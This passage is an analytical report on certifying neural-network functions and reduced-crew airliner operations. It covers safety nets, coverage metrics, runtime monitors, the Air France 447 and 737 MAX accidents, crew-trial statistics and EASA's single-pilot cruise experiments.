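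The "100% correct" guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. Between 1,250 and 3,000 feet of vertical separation, the points are 250 feet apart, so the system treats an intruder 2,120 feet above as if it were 2,000 feet above. The original tables interpolate between points instead. Damour and colleagues (2021) proved agreement over continuous regions for an earlier safety net, but only for a single time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. The simplified horizontal system in the 2026 study also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots.

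A safety net of this kind requires a complete table of right answers, which rules out most of the tasks engineers want neural networks for. Even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible versions, too many to list the right answer for each. The method is therefore good evidence that regulators could accept a network as a form of data compression, but it doesn't help with a network that interprets camera images.

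### Covering the design domain

When engineers cannot test every input, they have to show that their tests at least reach every part of the design domain. EASA requires test data to cover the whole domain with "the necessary level of completeness", but does not define that level.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose measuring coverage by dividing each parameter into intervals, or bins, with finer bins where safety is more sensitive to the value. Every combination of bins is a cell, and a cell is covered once a test falls inside it. Coverage is complete only when every relevant cell is covered, and the analysis lists the uncovered ones so that engineers can create tests for them.

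The number of cells grows quickly. In an example of vertical collision avoidance, 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed and 60 for the time to closest approach make 6.1 million cells. Adding one weather parameter with ten bins would make 61 million. The method therefore removes cells that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety. For example, if neither aircraft can climb or descend faster than 3,200 feet per minute, they can close a vertical gap of only about 530 feet in five seconds. An intruder 1,500 feet above, five seconds before closest approach, is not a threat, so engineers can drop that cell. Such rules remove about 60% of the cells in the example.

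Removing cells that are merely unlikely is more contentious, and Stefani and colleagues would do it only if the authority agreed. A learned function is most likely to lack training data for rare combinations, which are also where a lone pilot might most need help.

Full coverage is also weak evidence of correct behaviour. One successful test is enough to cover a cell, but the network might fail elsewhere in the same cell. Stefani and colleagues accept this and treat coverage as a precondition for trusting the tests. Coverage is probably most useful for exposing gaps in a test set, such as a lack of landings in heavy rain.

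### From an aircraft-level target to an error rate

Coverage shows where engineers have tested, but not how good the results need to be. Safety targets are probabilities per flight or per flight hour, while developers measure a network by the percentage of images it gets right. Pai connects the two with the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign, which a neural network detects in camera images.

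The safety assessment classes a missing or faulty warning as minor, with a limit of one in 1,000 per flight hour. A fault tree divides this limit among the possible causes and leaves 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs that the network misses. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The system examines 12 images in a row and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image is an independent trial, the probability of seven or more misses reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when the network misses the sign in 12.4% of images. Pai limits the miss rate to 10% to leave a margin, which lowers the probability to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Testers would need at least 26,393 independent images to check that the measured miss rate is close enough to the true one.

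A network that misses one image in ten can therefore satisfy a limit of one missed sign in 5,000, but only on the assumption that the images are independent. Under the same assumption, a network that misses 2% of images would satisfy a limit of two in a billion. The images are far from independent. The example allows for a taxiing speed of 30 knots, a detection distance of 85 metres, three seconds for the pilot to react and then firm braking. That leaves a little over a second for all 12 images, so they show the same sign in nearly the same light. Glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in all of them. In the worst case, where the network misses either every image or none, a 10% miss rate per image means one missed sign in ten, 500 times the limit of one in 5,000.

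Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that assuming they are is acceptable for setting requirements as long as engineers verify those requirements with realistic sequences. This works only if they verify the limit for the complete sequence, because a network can meet the limit for single images and still miss far too many signs. Even with no misses, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign to show with 95% confidence that the system meets a limit of one in 5,000. Pai's calculation also leaves out false warnings and assumes that nothing else on the airfield resembles the sign. Pai says the resulting requirements will be too optimistic until the method covers false detections.

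The limit is lenient because a pilot looking out of the window remains the main protection, and the system only helps if that pilot is distracted. If a lone pilot had to deal with a fault while taxiing, or if there were no pilot, a missed sign could be much more serious. The developer would then need a stricter limit for the same camera and network.

### How a runtime monitor works

Since testing cannot rule out every error, designers can limit the effects of errors with a runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks the learned function in operation. ASTM F3269, an industry standard practice, describes the usual arrangement. The complex function, here the learned one, normally controls the aircraft. If the monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching a limit, a switch transfers control to a trusted backup. The backup may fly less efficiently, but engineers can assure it by conventional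 means. The complex function then needs less assurance, because the safety argument relies mainly on the monitor, the switch and the backup.

The switching rule has to leave the backup enough time to stop the descent. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 feet per second and must not go below 1,000 feet. The monitor takes a reading every second and needs two readings in a row to rule out a glitch, and the switch takes another second. The aircraft may descend 150 feet before the backup acts. If the backup then pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft sinks about 155 feet more before it levels off. The switching threshold therefore has to be at least 1,305 feet, and higher if the aircraft is heavy or has lost an engine.

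Some monitors check whether the inputs resemble the training data. A network may be reliable in conditions like those it was trained on, and a monitor can hand over control when the aircraft leaves those conditions. A monitor could use the domain that Christensen, Köster and colleagues derive from recorded data, because each new condition receives a score that can be compared with the threshold.

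Alves and colleagues distinguish a conventional monitor from what they call a pervasive one. A conventional monitor checks a single function against its requirements, for example by comparing the fuel system's inputs and outputs with the rules for managing fuel. A learned function may have no such requirements, and a conventional monitor would not notice a pilot's mistake. The safe-flight monitor they propose for an automated crew member is pervasive because it checks the state of the whole aircraft and its surroundings, whoever is in control. It has to be physically separate from the other systems and use a different design, so that one fault does not disable both. It also needs reliable access to data from all over the aircraft, which airliners can already supply but smaller aircraft may not.

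Alves and colleagues estimate how good such a monitor has to be by adding two risks:

risk ≤ c₁ × F × M + c₂ × A

Here F is the probability that the pilot and automation together create a dangerous situation, M is the probability that the monitor misses it, and A is the probability of a false alarm. The costs of a missed danger and of a false alarm are c₁ and c₂. For catastrophic outcomes, F × M has to be about one in a billion per hour. They suggest 0.1 for M, a number they admit to "plucking from the air". Engineers could justify it by being 90% confident that the monitor has no faults. The pilot and automation would then have to create dangerous situations no more than once in 100 million hours, which is only ten times less strict than the requirement without a monitor.

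### Where monitors fail

A monitor is of little use if there is nothing safe to switch to. In level cruise, a simple autopilot can hold height and heading, but during a landing or after an engine failure, keeping the current course may be as dangerous as the fault. A pilotless aircraft that cannot hand over to a person may have to choose between continuing with a doubtful function and landing somewhere unsuitable. Collision avoidance poses the same problem because it is already the last resort. In the safety-net study, the correction table provides a backup only because the right answers were already known.

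A monitor that shares a sensor with the learned function can also fail to detect danger, because a wrong reading affects both. Suppose a fifth of all dangerous situations start with a fault in a shared sensor. The monitor would then miss about 20% of dangerous situations even if its own software were perfect, which is twice the 10% that Alves and colleagues allow. Separate sensors help unless they fail for the same reason, as when ice blocks several airspeed probes at once. The safety net has the same weakness, since a wrong altitude reading makes it issue an advisory that would be correct only if the reading were true.

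A monitor can also intervene too often. If it only warns the pilot, the pilot learns to ignore it after frequent false alarms. If it takes control, it may interrupt a safe manoeuvre close to the ground. Alves and colleagues set a limit of about one false alarm in 10,000 hours and say that meeting it while keeping the miss rate low is demanding. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would still have about 300 false alarms a year.

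A monitor based on the training data could do much worse. Developers who derive the design domain from recorded flights have to decide what share of normal conditions it may wrongly exclude. If they allow 1%, the monitor would wrongly place the aircraft outside its domain for an average of 36 seconds per hour of normal flight. They could ignore brief excursions or loosen the threshold, but the monitor would then react later, or not at all, when conditions really were unfamiliar. Unnecessary alerts are already a problem with conventional software. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues report that TCAS II often alerts pilots when there is no real threat, and that ACAS X is intended partly to reduce the resulting workload.

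## Showing that people and automation work together safely

An alert protects an aircraft only if the pilot understands it and acts in time. Engineers can't learn from testing a monitor by itself how a pilot will respond when it goes off during another problem. Crews lost control in the crash of Air France flight 447 and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, even though much of the automation worked as its designers intended. A manufacturer that relies on people and automation working together therefore needs evidence about how they perform together.

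### How the combination fails

Mode confusion happens when a pilot believes the automation is in one mode but it is in another, so a familiar action has an unexpected effect. In 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg while descending far too steeply. Investigators thought the crew had probably entered "33" for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode in which that meant 3,300 feet per minute.

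New aircraft bring new modes, such as an automated hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically, which Neogi, Graydon and colleagues discuss in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*. Designers could have this mode engage automatically below a certain ground speed, or have it slow the aircraft all the way to a hover point. Some versions could leave pilots less aware of what the aircraft is doing and make them keep checking the displays.

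Over-reliance on automation grows with its reliability, because a pilot who has watched a system work on a thousand flights has little reason to check it on the next. Neogi and colleagues point out that the 1951 report usually cited to show that humans are bad at monitoring says only that they are poor *passive* monitors. A pilot with an active part in the task may monitor well, so it matters whether the design gives the pilot one.

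Automation also gives pilots less practice at flying by hand. Those who rarely do it lose some of the skill, yet they must take over when the automation can't cope. The handover may be sudden, and a pilot who has only been watching must first work out the speed and attitude, which a pilot who was already flying would have a feel for. Neogi and colleagues warn that assessors may be unable to count on the pilot in a safety assessment if the pilot lacks time, awareness or skill.

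Finally, the pilot's beliefs about the aircraft can differ from the data the automation acts on, as in the landing-gear example, and the difference may go unnoticed until the aircraft does something unexpected.

### Air France 447

Several of these failures occurred together on flight 447. The flight-control computers of its Airbus A330 normally prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. When ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to "alternate law", a reduced mode without that protection. Two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night, without reliable airspeed readings.

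The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings that triggered it as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

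*Final Report* (2012), by the French accident investigator BEA, lists among the causes that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it. Alves and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that the pilot flying may have climbed because he fell back on a technique for use near the ground, where pulling the stick fully back gives the best climb without a stall if the protections are working. He would then have been relying on a protection that was no longer active, either because he missed the change of mode or because he didn't know what it meant.

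Two pilots at the controls and a third who joined them all failed to work out what was happening, so the accident does not simply show that larger crews are safer. But a lone pilot would have had the same displays and no one else to question the climb.

### The pilot in the 737 MAX safety assessment

The larger engines of the 737 MAX tended to pitch its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it could act again five seconds later.

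In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB, the US accident investigator, traced how an assumption about how pilots would respond became part of the safety assessment. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, correct it with normal use of the controls and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The FAA supported this in its guidance by telling applicants to assume that pilots take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces.

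On that basis, Boeing classed unwanted MCAS operation as major. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a design in which one false sensor reading could trigger MCAS.

Boeing tested pilots' response in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, but didn't simulate a cause for the movement. In the accidents, the cause was a false angle-of-attack reading, which also triggered several other warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the pilots in the simulator, who had one problem to solve, the accident crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

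| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° higher | Corrected several times, then turned off electric trim. Turned it on again, saw the problem return, and left it off | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° higher | Corrected more than 20 times in six minutes, but not fully at the end | All 189 on board died |
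| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° higher | Corrected partly, then turned off electric trim with the nose still heavy. Later apparently turned it on again | All 157 on board died |

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. In its assessment, Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser. MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots had trimmed, which probably made the problem harder to recognise.

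The Ethiopian crash is also evidence against relying on a better procedure. Four months earlier, the FAA had ordered an expanded procedure that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the electric trim off. The crew turned it off, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level.

### What regulators changed

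The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA for validated methods to check such assumptions, and for design standards that would help pilots see which action to take first. It compared the crews' situation with that on flight 447, where successive failure messages had not helped the pilots identify the blocked probes or the right procedure.

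Congress later barred the FAA from certifying large airliners that lack a crew-alerting system with certain functions, if the manufacturer applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020 (FAA, 2025). According to the FAA's *Notice 8110.119*, the agency must also set milestones during certification at which it checks whether a changing system has become novel or unusual. These checks address part of what went wrong with MCAS, which Boeing extended to lower speeds during development without changing its hazard class.

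The FAA also made permanent a procedure from the MAX's re-approval for including ordinary airline pilots in training evaluations, as described in Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*.

FlightGlobal reports that EASA, the European aviation regulator, conceded that a "disparity may exist" between the crew responses assumed in certification and those observed in service. The guidance on human-factors assessment that accompanies EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023) now describes a scenario-based method.

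Methods for predicting what pilots will do have developed more slowly. The FAA aimed to have new guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025 (Broderick, *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*). In 2025 Neogi and colleagues wrote that the industry still had no established document on how to validate the human side of a safety assessment, though an SAE subcommittee had begun drafting reports.

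### What CS 25.1302 asks of a cockpit

Paragraph 25.1302, which the European and American codes share, treats crew error as partly a matter of design. Pilots must have the controls and information they need for their tasks. These must be clear and accessible, and must show the effects of the pilots' actions. The equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and let pilots intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the design must also help them manage the errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service.

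The last requirement excludes skill-related errors in manual flying. An applicant can therefore meet the requirements without showing that a pilot who hasn't flown by hand for months could take over in a storm, even though a reduced-crew flight might depend on that. Neogi and colleagues see a more basic limitation in the requirements, which assume that the aircraft is a tool of the pilots responsible for it. An automated crew member that questions orders or plans its own actions doesn't fit that assumption well.

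Applicants usually start by predicting errors on paper. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), guidance from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, describes a method they can use to support their case for compliance. Trials with pilots are either evaluations or tests. An evaluation may use a prototype, and the authority is generally absent. A test uses equipment that conforms to the final design and normally takes place near the end of the programme, with the authority present. EASA has noted that authorities interpret and apply 25.1302 differently even though its text is harmonised, so one authority's acceptance of a trial does not guarantee another's.

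### Designing the trial

A trial can cover a whole flight, part of one or a single task. The MAX tests show why engineers should simulate the cause of a failure together with all its effects. For a reduced-crew aircraft, useful scenarios would include ones where the automation returns control to a busy pilot, refuses a command, or is wrong when the pilot is right. Two-pilot crews should fly comparable scenarios in today's aircraft, since they are the standard that reduced crews must match. The European experiments on extended minimum-crew operations are broadly of this kind.

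Manufacturers' test pilots are convenient participants, but they don't represent the people who will fly the aircraft well. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) advises against using any development pilot who helped design the system or plan the test. Airline pilots are usually most like the eventual users. GAMA recommends including some pilots near the minimum experience for the aircraft and others with more than 3,000 hours, both captains and first officers, and, where feasible, people from two or three linguistic or cultural backgrounds.

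Participants need enough training to rule out unfamiliarity with the equipment as the cause of a mistake. But if the training emphasizes one alert, pilots will expect it in the simulator, and the measured response times will be too short. Experimenters who want to control events can pair each participant with a "confederate", a pilot who knows the script. They also have to limit the number of emergencies per person, since repeated emergencies tire pilots and may teach them responses that would be wrong on the aircraft they normally fly.

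A safe landing is too crude a measure of success, so experimenters can also record how long the pilot takes to notice a problem and take the first correct action, which wrong actions come before it, and how far the aircraft strays from its path. They can pause the simulator and ask the pilot what mode the automation is in and what it will do next. This would reveal when a pilot did the right thing by luck while misunderstanding the system.

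### What three to five crews can establish

GAMA recommends three to five crews for a certification test, in line with EASA's guidance, and counts the authority's own crew among them. Each crew is the minimum size the manufacturer proposes, so a test for a single-pilot airliner could involve as few as three people.

A trial with five crews is good at finding common problems. If a design flaw affects a share p of crews, the probability that at least one of the five reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

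| Share of crews the flaw catches out | Chance that five crews reveal it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% |
| 1 in 5 | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |

A trial with five crews is nearly useless for showing that failures are rare. If all five respond correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 45%, the value of p for which (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 crews with no failures.

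Suppose an equipment failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major condition, and would destroy the aircraft unless the pilot responded correctly. Such accidents would stay below one in a billion hours only if pilots responded incorrectly in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. Demonstrating this would take about 30,000 crews, all of them successful. Running more scenarios with the same five crews would not be enough, because a pilot who misunderstands a system once is likely to do so again.

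No practical trial can justify treating the pilot as a component that almost never fails. The manufacturer can use trials to find and correct misleading designs, but it must also limit the harm when the pilot responds late or wrongly.

### A logic of knowledge and belief

Another way to look for rare misunderstandings is to describe the pilot's beliefs mathematically and let software search for dangerous combinations. In an appendix to their 2018 report, Alves and colleagues examined an "Agent Safety Logic" devised by Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe. K(P) means that the pilot knows statement P, and B(P) that the pilot believes it. The rules include:

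- if K(P), then P is true;
- if B(P), then the pilot does not also believe that P is false;
- if K(P), then B(P);
- if B(P), then B(K(P)), so a pilot who believes something also believes that they know it.

Ahrenbach and Goodloe's first example is Air India flight 855, whose captain rolled steeply left because his attitude indicator wrongly showed a right bank. Let P be "all the attitude indicators show a steep right bank". P was false, so the captain did not know it. In their logic, a rational pilot acts only on what they believe they know, so the captain believed that he knew P, written B(K(P)). Under the second rule, he did not also believe that he lacked this knowledge. Since knowing something implies believing it, he did not know that he lacked this knowledge either. Ahrenbach and Goodloe call this a failure of "negative introspection" and find the same failure in three other accidents,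 including Air France 447.

Alves and colleagues confirmed the proof with software but found it unconvincing. The formulas don't connect the indicators to the left turn. If P stood for "today is Christmas Day" on any other date, the crash would be explained in the same proof by the captain's ignorance of the date. The logic also omits a standard rule that people always know what they don't know, yet the accidents are then explained by a lack of that ability. A false belief explains Air India 855 more simply. In two of the other accidents, the pilots knew that their instruments were faulty but couldn't fly safely without them.

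They prefer to model the aircraft and the pilot as two sets of states, with the pilot's beliefs as variables that may lag behind the facts. A program called a model checker then searches the possible sequences for a dangerous one. In a deliberately simplified version of flight 447, it found a path to a stall in four steps:

1. The probes become blocked, the autopilot disconnects and stall protection is lost.
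2. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off, but still believes the protection works. The instruments start to conflict.
3. The pilot pulls back on the stick.
4. The aircraft stalls, just as the pilot's belief is corrected.

This is easier to follow than the logic, but it isn't a prediction, because the modellers had included the fatal pull among the pilot's possible actions. The technique would be more useful for comparing designs, for instance by checking whether the path disappears when a display makes the loss of protection obvious. Researchers would still need trials to find out whether real pilots notice that display. Alves and colleagues consider both approaches too immature to adopt or reject.

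### NASA's research on new roles

Between 2021 and 2024, NASA funded three university and industry teams to study unconventional divisions of work between people and machines. Neogi and colleagues summarise the results. They also cite a 2013 study, done for the FAA, of major incidents in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction.

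Researchers at Penn State simulated a day's work for a drone service that delivers cookies, with five aircraft making 60 flights. One battery had deteriorated, and if nobody noticed, a drone would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. None of the monitoring arrangements they tried detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked, and monitoring added to everyone's workload. It was also the task most easily postponed, because skipping a check usually has no visible consequence. The simulation used computer models in place of people, so the results show where monitoring can fail but not how often people would miss the fault.

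Automated verification cannot check a dangerous scenario that engineers left out of the model, so Iowa State researchers extended STPA to look for such omissions. An MIT team extended STPA to cover unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers. The team reviewed 101 interactions in aerospace systems and found that designs not yet in service tended to involve more complex forms of collaboration, such as authority that shifts during an operation. The sample came largely from research on teaming, so it may exaggerate the trend.

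The third team, led by Collins Aerospace, built the autonomous co-pilot framework mentioned earlier and added a function that learned when a pilot wanted warnings about position errors. The function produced fewer false alarms when it learned separate preferences for each type of error and phase of flight. Its warning thresholds settled after about 35 trials with scripted responses, but their final values depended on the starting values. The researchers did not show that a pilot's preferences are safe, and a pilot who finds warnings annoying could teach the system to give them too late.

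### One operator supervising several aircraft

The Penn State simulation is relevant to supervising several aircraft remotely because it involved spreading attention and information across a fleet. Neogi and colleagues describe what a remote operator would need for this job, including displays that keep the operator busy enough to stay alert but not overloaded. They report no trial showing how many aircraft one person can safely supervise.

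If each aircraft needs one minute of attention every ten minutes, one operator who switches between aircraft without delay can handle at most ten during routine work. If the operator also needs half a minute to recall each aircraft's situation, the limit falls to six. Neither limit allows time for an emergency.

The FAA already allows one person to supervise several small drones in some operations, but it approves each case through a waiver. Neogi and colleagues expect approvals to extend gradually to riskier flights. Experience with parcel drones can show whether the displays and handovers work, but it is weaker evidence for passenger aircraft, whose operators can't accept the loss of a vehicle. Remote-control centres for ships also have to work out how many vessels one person can watch.

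### Who has the last word

Manufacturers already disagree about whether the pilot or the automation should have final authority when they conflict. Airbus's flight-control computers normally block commands beyond certain limits, while Boeing has traditionally let a determined pilot override such protections. The accidents don't show which approach is safer. On flight 447, the computers stopped providing this protection when the pilots most needed it. On the 737 MAX, pilots could overrule MCAS, but they had to keep doing so until they found the switches that stopped it.

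The legal dispute is about command. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, Blanks, Cook and colleagues distinguish command from control, the task of flying the aircraft. Automation could do all the flying while a person kept command, the power to decide. In an emergency, American rules allow only the pilot in command, not the airline, to depart from the regulations. EASA's position is that "a human is always in command".

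Blanks and colleagues, several of whom work for drone and air-taxi companies, ask whether anyone has to exercise that command during the flight. An operator could decide in advance how the automation should respond to each emergency and have the regulator approve the responses. The people responsible would then have time to think, and others could check their decisions. Planning this way might eventually make a pilot in command unnecessary. But it works only for emergencies that somebody foresaw, and the 2013 study found that pilots often had to deal with malfunctions for which no procedure existed.

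Blanks and colleagues are firmer on accountability, which they think can rest only with people or organisations. They find it logical that the operator would remain accountable for the automation's decisions, as an airline does for maintenance that it contracts out. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an airline can check a repair against the manual but may be unable to tell why a learned function chose one airport over another. They accept that operators would need some insight into how the automation decides, and that manufacturers would have to define its limits.

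Keeping a human nominally in command can also make matters worse. Neogi and colleagues describe an "authority–responsibility mismatch", in which one party has the authority to act but another is responsible for the result. The responsible party then has the extra work of monitoring the other. A remote pilot in command of six aircraft would be responsible for decisions on all of them while following only one closely at a time. Blanks and colleagues leave open how command should work in that case.

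## The European study of airliners flown by one pilot in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers approached EASA with proposals for extended minimum-crew operations, and the agency commissioned a study of whether one pilot could fly in cruise as safely as two. NLR led the work, and its German counterpart, DLR, ran the simulator experiments. In their final report of June 2025, Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety can "currently not be demonstrated".

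### The concept and its nearest precedent

In the concept studied, one pilot may be alone at the controls for up to 150 minutes. This includes the time the other pilot needs to wake up, recover and hear what has happened, so the sleep is shorter. A single-pilot segment can begin only if the autopilot is engaged, the aircraft has no serious fault, and the crew foresee no weather or airspace problem that would cut it short. Before they separate, the pilots review the state of the aircraft, the route ahead and the emergency procedures. The pilot at the controls can end the segment early by calling the other one back.

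Airlines can already let one pilot sleep while the other flies, which EASA's guidance calls controlled rest. Controlled rest differs from the proposed single-pilot segments mainly in length.

| | Controlled rest today | Cruise segment in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the flight | Occasional | Planned |
| Longest opportunity to sleep | 45 minutes | About 130 minutes |
| Recovery before taking the controls | 20 minutes | 15 or 20 minutes, depending on the experiment |
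| Time the other pilot flies alone | About 65 minutes | Up to 150 minutes |
| Where the pilot sleeps | Cockpit seat | Cockpit seat or a separate rest area |
| Check on the pilot who stays awake | Frequent contact with the cabin crew | A monitoring system, perhaps with visits from the cabin crew |

Rutten and colleagues treat occasional controlled rest as part of normal operations, so the standard the new concept has to meet already includes some time with only one pilot awake. They give no figures for how often something has gone wrong during controlled rest, although these would be the most direct evidence of what might go wrong in longer single-pilot segments.

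### Twenty-five scenarios

Rutten and colleagues compared the two ways of flying using 25 scenarios, such as a fuel leak, a call from air traffic control or a bomb threat. They grouped the scenarios by whether the crew has to manage the coordination of the flight, the aircraft's movement, its path, or a contingency. For each scenario, they started from what two pilots do today and worked out what would change if one of them were resting. They did not estimate how probable the scenarios were, so they produced a list of gaps but no overall level of risk.

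Two gaps recur throughout the list: nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions, and help comes late. The usual response to a difficulty is to end the segment, but for many scenarios Rutten and colleagues could not define when the pilot should do so. The timing depends on the flight and on the pilot's physical and mental state, so a pilot who has been alone for two hours has to judge their own fitness to continue.

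Other gaps arise in particular scenarios. If an autopilot fault changes the aircraft's speed or attitude, the pilot must act immediately, possibly while dealing with several alerts at once. A false satellite position may cause no alert at all, so only an attentive pilot would notice it. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025) describes this kind of interference as a growing threat, especially near conflict zones. An unruly passenger or hijacker could stop the resting pilot from reaching the cockpit. Rutten and colleagues could not establish that a sleeping pilot would get a mask on within the 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness that follow a rapid loss of pressure at 35,000 feet.

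One gap, unrelated to automation, concerns toilet breaks. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in throughout the segment in case of turbulence, yet healthy pilots average only a little over two hours between visits to the toilet. If the need becomes urgent before the other pilot has fully woken up, the lone pilot counts as incapacitated and nobody fully alert is available to take over. Shorter segments would reduce this problem but give the resting pilot less sleep.

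### An engine fire after a short sleep

The first experiment examined sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes how crews came to an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning, after about three and a half hours of sleep. At six they took over a simulated flight from Munich to Cape Verde. Half an hour later, the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat while electrodes on his face recorded it, and the captain flew alone.

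For three of the crews, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full 150 minutes, including 20 for recovery, and faced the same closure and fire about 40 minutes after the segment ended.

The researchers had wanted ten crews to fly both versions, so that they could compare each crew with itself. Only five volunteered in ten months of recruitment. Fischer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the early start, the lack of payment and the political sensitivity of the subject. Each crew then flew only one version, and the researchers could not run the statistical tests they had planned.

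| Average time from the fire warning | Segment completed (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

The crews with a newly woken pilot fought the fire almost as quickly as the others. They took much longer to clear the warning, largely because one crew needed 11 minutes, but that step is not urgent.

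These times are weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. The two woken pilots with usable recordings had slept for only 38 minutes on average, and both woke from light sleep. Sleep inertia also tends to affect accuracy more than speed, and the experiment mainly measured speed. The crews' choices of a new airport would have been a better test of judgement, but Fischer and colleagues considered the sample too small to analyse them.

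One of the three woken first officers also judged himself unfit to act, and his captain did both jobs. Rutten and colleagues don't mention him when they summarise the trial as having found no effect on crew performance. Three cases are too few to give a useful rate, since one in three is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere between about 1% and 91%. The result is still serious for an operation that relies on the second pilot's help.

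Rutten and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effects of sleep inertia lasted up to 35 minutes, a figure from the project's literature review, EASA's *Duration of Sleep Inertia*. This is longer than the recovery period in either experiment and the 20 minutes in today's guidance on controlled rest. But Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon, who also reviewed the literature, found that the studies could not support a meta-analysis, and they call any extrapolation to pilots' performance hypothetical. Sleep inertia can be worse after sleep loss or on waking from deep sleep. Longer segments allow more deep sleep, so a pilot who has rested well may perform worse in the first minutes after an alarm.

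### The pilot who stays awake

The captains in the A320 experiment may have been a bigger problem than the first officers. Four of the five reported high levels of fatigue while flying alone, which Rutten and colleagues report as 80% of crews. For the two who flew a full segment, the average sleepiness rating rose from 5 out of 9 at the start of the simulation to 8.5 two hours later. Several captains thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One expected that fatigue would soon have forced him to end the segment if the airport had not closed.

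The experiment cannot show how much of this came from being alone. The captains had slept little and had been awake since before three, and no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake throughout for comparison. The captains also had to go without coffee and snacks, and some moved about less than usual to avoid waking their colleague. According to Rutten and colleagues, EASA's *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (2024), another of the project's literature reviews, found a lack of evidence on the effects of long periods alone in a cockpit.

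The captains were also reluctant to end the segment, although they quickly recognised that the airport closure required it. One worked more slowly to give his first officer time to wake up, and later wondered whether the arrangement might lead pilots to make unsafe decisions in other situations. A captain has time to let a colleague wake up when the destination airport closes while the aircraft is still far away, but not during a fire or a loss of control.

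### A sick passenger and a double hydraulic failure

The second experiment examined how splitting up a crew affects decisions. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe nine days of tests in September 2024 with an Airbus A350 simulator at Lufthansa's training centre in Munich. The resting pilot did not sleep but waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and returned about two minutes after being called. To represent sleep inertia, that pilot then had to spend 15 minutes in the cockpit without taking any action or joining in decisions.

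The pilot in command always rested while the other pilot flew. Niedermeier and Buch chose this arrangement partly because a captain might have made the decisions alone. All the participants knew that something would interrupt the segment, which probably made them more alert than on an ordinary night over the Atlantic.

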